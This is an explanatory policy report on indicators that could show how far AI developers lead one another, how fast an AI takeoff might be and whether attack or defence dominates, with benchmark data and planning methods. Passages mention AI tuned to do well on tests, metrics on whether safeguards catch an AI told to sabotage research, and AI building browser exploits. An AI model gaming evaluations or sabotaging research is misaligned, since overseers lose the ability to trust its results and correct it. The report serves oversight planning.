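# Signposts that would reveal which AI strategic regime the world is in

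## The three unknowns behind AI strategy and what a signpost is

A signpost is an observable indicator, chosen in advance, whose value would show that an assumption behind a strategy holds or fails. The idea comes from military planning. It suits AI policy because governments and AI companies have to pick strategies for advanced AI before they can check the assumptions those strategies rest on. Three unknowns matter most:

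- the lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually in calendar months;
- takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it;
- the offense–defense balance, meaning the relative ease of attacking and defending at a given level of technology and investment.

A strategic regime is a combination of the three unknowns under which one kind of AI strategy does better than others. A plan that makes sense for a country a year ahead of its rivals may be reckless if its lead is only seven weeks.

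### What each unknown looks like, high and low

Large leads have occurred. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates models' general capability on a single scale, for roughly a year. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the next-longest stay at the top was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reported that the top spot had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

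In October 2026 the lead was small, with three companies within three points of one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The seven-week figure does understate a company's lead, because a model can lose first place to its own successor. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o1 at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, with two models that each led for about three.

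The extremes of takeoff speed are still hypothetical. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the fast case to an older picture of AI, in which a program resembling a chess engine improves itself without long training and goes from human level to strongly superintelligent in hours to weeks. Today's large language models need lengthy training runs, so he expects months to years at the quickest. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the best ECI score has so far risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. This trend is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than it seems, because takeoff speed concerns what happens after AI reaches human-level research ability, and a straight line up to that point is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff afterward.

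Cybersecurity offers current examples of both ends of the offense–defense balance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and it gave partner organizations early access so that they could fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This seems to help defenders, provided the fixes reach users. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from patches that had not yet reached users. Attackers can use a published fix to work out the flaw and exploit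 it until people install the fix, so the same burst of bug-finding can help either side.

Eric Drexler, in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, doubts that "defense-dominant" is a useful label for a technology. The label assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on a similar scale, but he expects AI to make very unequal deployments feasible. A defender who fields a hundred times as much equipment can win despite a technical disadvantage. The definition of the offense-defense balance therefore has to hold investment fixed.

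### Which strategy each regime favors

Suppose one developer is a year ahead, takeoff lasts a few weeks, and attackers have an advantage over defenders. The leader finishes its takeoff before the runner-up's begins. By then the leader might hold technologies that were otherwise decades away, and could use them to disarm rivals before they retaliate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale defines it as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. The main argument for acting decisively in this regime is that a competitor may catch up if the leader waits.

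The main counterargument is that a lead in AI may not convert into a lead in power. New weapons need energy, physical experiments and integration into existing forces. Secrets also leak, and a victim might still launch a few nuclear missiles. The United States held a comparable lead from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when it alone had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union was catching up. Some senior officers urged a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled at the expected death toll. This very large lead went unused, which is presumably why Pimpale includes political will in his definition.

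According to Pimpale's summary, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that countries that expect to be dominated will attack the leader's AI program first, by hacking or by force. Pimpale adds that frontier AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both. An advantage to attackers therefore gives the runner-up, as well as the leader, a stronger case for striking.

Under the opposite assumptions, several developers are weeks apart, takeoff lasts years and defenders have the edge. No project gets far enough ahead to dictate terms, there is time to negotiate and inspect, and spending on defense improves safety. Drexler argues that rivals in this situation would do better to coordinate, by deploying defensive systems together and verifying what each has deployed. He considers planning to win a bad bet for everyone, because no competitor can predict the pace of AI, its rivals' new weapons or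 the outcome of a war in which both sides use adaptive AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer resilience. They want the United States to harden its AI industry and prepare counters to AI-enabled attack, without making its security depend on winning the race or slowing it.

Coordination is hard because it requires rivals to agree. Drexler concedes that reversing present policy would be unrealistic and that recognizing a shared interest does not guarantee acting on it, so he asks only for contingency plans that governments could adopt at a late stage. Those plans depend on designing and deploying defenses very quickly, which AI does not yet make possible. Close competition can also make restraint harder, because a developer seven weeks ahead would lose its lead by pausing for two months. Resilience does not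 require rivals to agree, but it takes time to build, and a fast takeoff may not leave enough.

If each unknown is either high or low, there are eight combinations, and in only two do all three point the same way. In the other six, the unknowns interact. A seven-week lead is decisive if takeoff lasts two weeks, because the leader finishes before anyone else starts, but it covers about 7% of a two-year takeoff. The lead matters relative to the length of the takeoff, so measuring either alone can mislead badly. If a large lead is combined with a slow takeoff and an advantage to attackers, rivals have a year or more to watch the leader pull away and easy ways to sabotage it, so even the leader has reason to want a deal. The evidence from late 2026 is also mixed, with small gaps between released models, no clear reading on takeoff, and some cyber results that favor attackers and others that favor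 defenders.

### Where signposts come from

Policymakers often see the forces behind a crisis and still fail to plan for its worst form. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as examples, and concludes that leaders must be ready to adapt their plans as AI develops. A method for adapting plans in this way has existed since the early 1990s.

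In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues described a planning method they developed for the US Army at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. The Cold War had just ended, and plans that assumed a single most likely future had become dangerous. Planners using the method start with an existing plan and list its important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. They work out which assumptions could fail within the planning period and define signposts for them. Then they choose shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails.

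Dewar and colleagues ask what could happen rather than what will. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran the continent, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or the threat disappeared. Planners would not have ranked the last as the most plausible, but it is what happened. By the same logic, someone who thinks a fast AI takeoff is unlikely should still watch for one if it would make their strategy fail.

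The RAND team defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption." Most of the difficulty is in "clearly," because the indication must be both unambiguous and genuine. One of the Army's imagined futures had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish that this had happened, and the RAND team thought seven in a row would not either. Each would only be a corroborating instance, and someone would have to judge how many are enough. One hacked browser or one record score is about as inconclusive. The RAND team also worried that an indication might not be genuine, since an opponent could deceive observers by sending false messages. AI has a milder version of this problem, since a developer can tune a model to do well on particular tests.

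A good signpost also has to appear early. In one of the RAND team's examples, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, an investment that assumed gas prices would hold up. Prices could collapse if relations between the Soviet Union and NATO thawed and Europe dropped its informal limit on Soviet gas, so Shell watched Soviet politics. By the time prices showed that the assumption was wrong, Shell would already have built the platform. Warning time is the time between a readable signal and the last moment when the necessary response is still possible. For some assumptions it is close to zero. The RAND team cite the surprise of anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, and advise hedging against that sort of failure immediately.

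*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) applies these ideas to water management in the Rhine delta, where nobody knows how fast the climate will change. It treats a strategy as a sequence of actions, each with a tipping point at which it no longer meets its objectives and planners must switch to another. In the paper's illustrative map, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts only about five years more, while two others work for a century in every scenario. Choosing the cheap stopgap is acceptable only if planners can still switch later. Drexler's proposal to keep competing now and pivot to cooperation later has the same form, so it is acceptable only if the pivot remains possible.

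It is hard to show how well these planning methods work. Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Haasnoot and colleagues quoted them twenty years later, and their own evidence is a worked application of their method to the Rhine delta.

### Signposts, triggers and forecasts

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish a signpost, which is the information to track, from a trigger, which is the value of a signpost at which a named actor has agreed to reconsider or act. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, treat the two as parts of one monitoring system that collects the evidence used to activate the next action. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, leaving at least enough time to carry out the response.

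A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is. It can serve as a signpost. In Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), for example, the host of an outdoor dinner learns from a morning forecast of rain that the assumption of warm weather may be wrong. But the forecast alone does not include the plan, the assumption or the decision to move indoors.

The ECI can illustrate a forecast, a signpost and a trigger. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Adding a year's rise of 14 points gives a forecast of 188 for November 2027. The yearly rise is a signpost for anyone whose strategy assumes steady progress. A trigger could be a government's public commitment to open emergency talks if the best score rises by 14 points within six months, double the usual pace. The plan would still work if the forecast were wrong, as long as somebody reads the signpost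 in time.

### Open-weight models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor users' requests, refuse them or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox test. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, and users can strip out safeguards. A closed developer's lead over open-weight models therefore has different consequences from its lead over closed rivals, because it determines how soon a capability becomes available to everyone.

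Comparing any two models is awkward, because developers test them on different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and each benchmark can distinguish models only within a certain range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score around zero on a very hard mathematics test, though GPT-4 is far more capable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. For example, if model A takes an easy test and a medium one, and model B takes the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test show how A and B compare. B's two scores then show how much harder the hard test is than the medium one. The researchers linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores.

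The calculation estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit this relation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is how sharply scores change around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 ECI points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

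The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and converting a difference into months of lead takes a further step. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's capability and that they used one for simplicity. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did the reverse. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split in 2026: Astra led the overall index, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it 167 to 164 on software engineering. Scores also change after publication because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical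 model as results come in. Lee put Astra's overall score at 166, and the October brief put it at 169. That three-point shift is as large as the entire gap between the three leading companies that month.

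## Choosing indicators and fixing in advance what they would mean

A three-point move in the Epoch Capabilities Index could mean that one company has pulled ahead, or only that Epoch AI has refitted its statistics. Someone who sees the number before deciding which it is can easily pick the reading that suits the strategy they already hold. The way around this is to settle the meaning first, in five steps:

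1. Name the assumption that the strategy rests on.
2. List what observers would see if it were false, and what they would see if it were true.
3. Pick the observation that best separates the two cases.
4. Set a threshold clear enough that nobody can argue about whether the signal has arrived.
5. Name a date for checking it and a person or office that will do the checking.

The assumptions worth this effort are the important ones that could fail, which Dewar's 2002 book calls load-bearing and vulnerable. Planners often overlook such assumptions in their own plans. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. He was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar suggests that planners list every load-bearing assumption they can think of and show the list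 to outsiders, who will often add one that seems obvious. In AI, a strategy that relies on public test scores to measure the lead assumes that companies release their best models promptly.

### How well an observation separates two cases

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the assumption is false) / P(observation if the assumption is true)

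A ratio of 1 means the observation should not change anyone's confidence in the assumption. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the assumption is false by ten, and a ratio below 1 lowers those odds.

Intelligence analysts use the term diagnosticity for how much a piece of evidence helps in judging between hypotheses. Heuer (1999) explains how to assess it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts to list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then work out which items are most diagnostic. In another chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he warns that a large body of evidence for a favored view may fit other views too. He advises people who think they already know the answer to ask what would change their mind, and then look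 for it.

Suppose a government office's plan assumes a slow takeoff. The office puts the chance of a fast one at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and considers four things it might see in the coming year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Possible observation | Chance if takeoff is slow | Chance if takeoff is fast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sets a new record on a general capability index | 99% | 100% | 1.01 |
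| AI writes a larger share of the leading company's code than last year | 97% | 99% | 1.02 |
| AI both writes and reviews most of that company's code changes | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| The measured pace of AI progress doubles | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The record should raise the office's estimate of a fast takeoff only from 10% to about 10.1%, however spectacular the demonstration that comes with it, because an indicator that rises in every regime is useless for telling regimes apart. A doubling in the pace of progress would raise the estimate to 53%. A year without one should lower it to about 5.5%, because a fast takeoff would produce a doubling half the time. The office needs to write down both figures beforehand, or it will probably treat the doubling as news and ignore the quiet year.

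Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chooses between indicators in much this way. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she would rather know what fraction of code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed than the share of code that AI writes, which chief executives may boast about. That share can keep rising while people still check every line, but the fraction she prefers stays low as long as human review is the bottleneck.

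Some indicators fail because they could change for too many reasons. If AI takes over research work, computing should take up a larger share of a company's research budget and salaries a smaller one. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that computing's share would also rise if the company trained bigger models, paid more for chips or wasted capacity. A comparison can sometimes help separate these causes. They suggest comparing the computing power a company uses to run AI for its own research with the computing power it uses to serve customers. Ordinary growth should raise both, while automation should raise the internal use faster.

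### What the published lists try to tell apart

Four published lists offer indicators, but they address different questions. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years away. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. Much as in the second step of the procedure, he writes out the slowest and fastest scenarios he finds credible, then takes his indicators from the differences between them.

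In the slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for new ideas, breakthroughs come every few years, and there is no upheaval by 2035. In the fast scenario, AI-generated training data and AI-run experiments build on each other, though Newman still finds AGI hard to imagine before the end of 2028. The indicators that distinguish the two include whether AI gets better at problems without clear right answers, whether people hand it tasks lasting many hours, and whether spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically. If the fast scenario were right, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026, with at least one fundamentally new technique each year. The dates make his list checkable, but the wording is less precise, since one of his tests is whether a model "consistently wows people." He also concedes that people outside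 the leading companies may not be able to see the most important indicator, which is how much AI is accelerating AI research.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on that indicator. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and proposes fourteen indicators. Three are broad abilities, such as handling messy, poorly specified tasks. Four are benchmarks for increasingly high-level research skills: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. The other seven are signs from inside AI companies, such as hiring patterns and the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI. Toner and colleagues rate three of the fourteen as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of task AI can complete, the measured rate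 of research progress, and researchers' own impressions.

The workshop report describes four ways in which automation might go:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- In a fizzle, automation also keeps increasing, but the resulting discoveries are too small to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks, some parts of research resist automation and hold back the whole.
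- In an expanding pie, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

AI takes over much of the research in all four regimes, at least for a while, so the amount of automation has a likelihood ratio near 1 for much of the period. Measured progress better distinguishes an explosion from a fizzle. A better test for the expanding pie, also on the list, is whether researchers keep taking on unfamiliar kinds of work.

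Even good data may not settle the dispute, because both sides can explain away what they did not expect. In an example from Toner and colleagues, someone who expects a plateau could cite models' trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard, while someone who expects an explosion could blame the software tools and predict that performance will jump once they improve. This is a strong reason to ask both sides for probabilities before the evidence arrives. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does something similar by asking 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters what AI will be doing in six months, one year and five years. If the two camps give the same probabilities for everything observable in the next year, no signpost will separate them in that time, and the only protection is to hedge against both outcomes.

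Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, also propose fourteen measures, but they care as much about the consequences of automation as about its extent. They want to know whether AI speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Their metrics fall into four categories:

- five experimental metrics, such as how often a company's safeguards catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research;
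- two survey metrics, covering staff views on productivity and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions;
- three operational metrics, such as the rate of defects in AI-produced work;
- four organizational metrics, such as headcount and computing's share of research spending.

They recommend reading the metrics together. Heavier use of AI in major decisions is more worrying if defects are also rising.

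Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics have two weaknesses as warnings of a fast takeoff. Many of them record automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the most important change. If AI does everything except set the direction of research, automating that last task might greatly accelerate progress but barely move the metrics. Headcount could even mislead, because people become more valuable while they are the remaining bottleneck, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring.

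*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), has the broadest scope. Large language models did most of the drafting, under the direction of RAND researchers. The report matches each of five areas to the disputes it could help settle. For instance, the share of AI research that AI automates bears on whether progress will accelerate, and the cost of training runs bears on whether larger models will keep improving. The report also gives two example triggers, either of which should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first is AI autonomously completing software projects that last several weeks, and the second is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

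Neither trigger is ready for use. The software trigger doesn't specify a success rate or whether the weeks are the AI's working time or the time a human would take to do the same job. The research trigger depends on what the 50% is a percentage of. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, so if the measure is the share of new code, one company was already at the threshold.

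The 50% could instead refer to researchers' working time. If AI does half the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, research at most doubles in speed, which is about the speed-up in Newman's slow scenario. At 90%, research could speed up at most tenfold. Crossing 50% may therefore be good evidence against very long timelines, as RAND intends, but it is weak evidence for a fast takeoff.

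| List | What it tries to tell apart | Thresholds | Dates | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | AGI within a few years, or a slow path to 2035 | Mostly qualitative | 2025 and 2026 | None |
| Toner and colleagues | Automated research that accelerates, or levels off | None | None | None for each indicator |
| Chan and colleagues | Oversight and safety research that keep up, or fall behind | None | None | Companies, governments and third parties |
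| Sarma and colleagues | Opposing answers to five disputes about AI's path | Two examples | None | Decision-makers in general |

No list completes all five steps, and all of them emphasize takeoff speed and timelines. None is designed to measure how far one developer is ahead of another. Only RAND's list has an area for cyber capabilities, and that area covers what AI can do rather than whether attackers or defenders gain more.

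### Whether the signal comes in time

A signal can be highly diagnostic and still arrive too late. Dewar's book has a section on linking signposts to warning times, and the link comes down to a sum:

time to measure + time to confirm + time to decide + time to carry out the response < time left

The time left ends at the same moment as warning time but starts earlier, with the underlying change rather than the first readable signal.

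Suppose the office in the invented example would respond to a fast takeoff by sending inspectors into the leading AI companies. Detecting a doubling in the pace of progress takes six months, because it requires two quarterly readings. Confirming it takes two months, deciding takes two more, and recruiting and deploying inspectors takes four, for a total of 14 months. If a fast takeoff leaves only 12 months to respond after the doubling, the office's most diagnostic signpost fails the test.

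The signpost of AI writing and reviewing most code changes would appear earlier, with 16 months left. The office could respond in ten months: three to measure it, one to confirm it, two to decide and four to deploy. But a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises the chance of a fast takeoff only to 22%, which may not justify inspections. The office can use both signposts by starting recruitment and training when the code signpost appears. This cuts deployment from four months to one, so the response to a doubling takes 11 months instead of 14 and just fits in the time available.

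As in this example, earlier indicators are often less accurate. Toner and colleagues note that benchmarks can show an AI ability before companies adopt it, but don't reflect real working conditions. Information from inside companies reflects those conditions but tends to arrive later.

Companies usually publish test scores when they release a product, so they could have a much stronger model for months before outsiders know. Cotra suggests that they publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, which would cap the time to measure. She also worries that confirming and deciding would be slow if a small agency with few technical staff had sole access to the data, because it would struggle to interpret the data quickly or raise a credible alarm. She compares this to fighting COVID-19 with only governments able to see the epidemiological data.

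### Where to set the threshold

Setting a threshold involves the same tradeoff, since a higher one gives fewer false alarms but may leave too little time to respond. Suppose the office waited until AI wrote and reviewed 80% of code changes instead of most of them. The invented probabilities might become 5% in a slow takeoff and 40% in a fast one, for a better likelihood ratio of 8. But the office would miss more fast takeoffs altogether, and if only eight months remained when the threshold was reached, the ten-month response would come too late. A sensible rule is to set the threshold as high as the timing test allows.

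How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much is lost by responding needlessly. At 22%, the office would prepare needlessly about 3.6 times for every time it was right. Preparing is worthwhile if the benefit of being ready for a fast takeoff is more than 3.6 times the loss from preparing needlessly once. Training a few inspectors could easily meet that condition, but halting AI development might not.

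Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against tolerating false alarms about advanced AI. Some people argue that false alarms hardly matter, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Evaluation skills and monitoring are also useful even if AGI takes until 2050. But premature regulation can favor large incumbents, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody will ever be able to count the research that never happened. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument for preparing early, taken far enough, can justify almost any level of precaution.

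The main objection to fixing thresholds in advance is that they go out of date. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which leading models clustered in the high 80s. METR designed its measure of how long a task AI can complete to avoid this problem, but its tasks can saturate quickly too, according to the GovAI team's summary post, also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Even RAND's report is partly out of date. One of its tables puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, while another chapter gives a score of about 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

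Sarma and colleagues caution against treating indicators as trip wires. AI has passed professional exams, saturated benchmarks meant to last for years and gained consumers quickly, yet policy did not change dramatically after any of these developments. They conclude that indicators should structure a continuing assessment without committing anyone to a specific response. This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because they name nobody who had promised to act when AI passed an exam. Their summary also recommends explicit triggers for reassessment. A commitment to reconsider a plan by a certain date is much easier to keep than a commitment to a particular response, and less likely to be wrong.

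Thresholds also last longer if they refer to the development that matters rather than a test score. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has used a threshold of two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, within a single year. Models can't saturate that threshold, though it is harder to measure than a test score. When models do saturate a test, the signpost's owner can return to the written assumption and choose another measure of it. The owner should choose before seeing the next reading, because a threshold moved after the result is known no longer tests the assumption.

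## Measuring the gap between leading developers

The gap between two AI developers can mean the difference between their index scores today, or the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current score. At a steady pace the two are proportional:

gap in months = gap in points / points the leader gains per month

At the usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, a follower three months behind is 3.5 points behind. Suppose the leader then doubles its pace, and the follower speeds up enough to cut its lag to two months. The gap in months has shrunk by a third, but the gap in points has grown to 4.7. If the leader's pace halves instead and the follower slips to four months behind, the gap in points falls to 2.3. News that a gap is closing is hard to interpret without knowing whether the gap is measured in months or points, and how fast the leader is moving.

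With real data, converting points to months at a single rate could be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which include the best Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

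Scores jump with each new model, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) measures the gap from each of those two models to get a range, then checks it against fitted trend lines. The article distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. The forward-looking gap is closer to what a strategist wants to know, but estimating it requires a forecast.

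### The three leading companies

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI was slightly ahead of Google, on the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Company | Best score, October 27 | Best score, November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
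| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The November scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each company's best score rose 5 to 10 points in three weeks, and only 5 points separated first place from third in November. The ranking on any given day therefore depends heavily on which company released a model most recently.

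Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, five points above the 169 at which Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in October. That gap is about four months of progress at the usual pace, but less than two and a half months at the rate of scaling01's July trend line for Anthropic alone, which rose by 25 points a year.

The margins of error are wider than these gaps. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, with an interval from 155 to 166, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 157 and 156, with slightly wider intervals. Much of this uncertainty probably affects all the scores together, since even GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, has an interval from 146 to 158. The differences between companies are therefore more certain than the individual scores, but a gap of two or three points is too small to show which company is ahead.

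### The United States and China

Every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap with its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on individual tasks, using a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. The 28-point margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress at the pace between GPT-5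 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were not public.

The same problem arose in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. scaling01 calculated that the model was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months behind on the ECI. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the latest figure, based on Artificial Analysis' new Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

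| Date | Chinese model | Test | Months behind | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Best models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average | Ranged from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 | 2 on DeepSeek's chosen tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 | About 3 to 7, from the score's 90% interval |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | 2.9 on trend lines |
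| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 (93 days) | Measured at release, so it has grown since |

A reasonable summary is that China was three to eight months behind in 2026. The shortest lags deserve the least weight, because they come from tests that a developer chose or could easily prepare for.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows the gap in time diverging from the gap in scores. It took 93 days to match an American model, which is short by historical standards. But it was 12 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in late October, and Claude Fable 5.2 widened that gap to 19 points within three weeks.

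Percentages can make a gap look even smaller, because a small percentage can represent months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, weeks before CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 was only about 4% ahead of Kimi K2.6, but that was 6.6 points, or nearly six months at the usual pace.

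### Why a measured gap can be wrong

Public scores miss unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at about 161. The first comparable model Anthropic released publicly, Claude Fable 5, scored 160 and came out in June. An outsider relying on public releases would have learned three and a half months late that Anthropic had reached this level, a delay longer than some of the gaps in the table. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing delays American companies' releases by about an extra month.

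Even the release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI's data gives two dates for OpenAI's o3, its announcement in December 2024 and its release in April 2025. The choice of date changes the measured lag of any model that matched o3 by almost four months.

Developers can tune models to well-known tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Tuning would produce a wider gap on the private test, but so would a real weakness in long software tasks.

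Artificial Analysis had a similar result when it changed its index. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5, and by October the gap to the leader was down to 3. The firm began adding private tests in September to prevent gaming. In late October it moved to a version in which private or held-out material makes up 60% of the weight, and the gap immediately rose to 12 points. The new version also has harder science and coding tasks, so some of the increase may come from a change in the skills tested rather than from less gaming.

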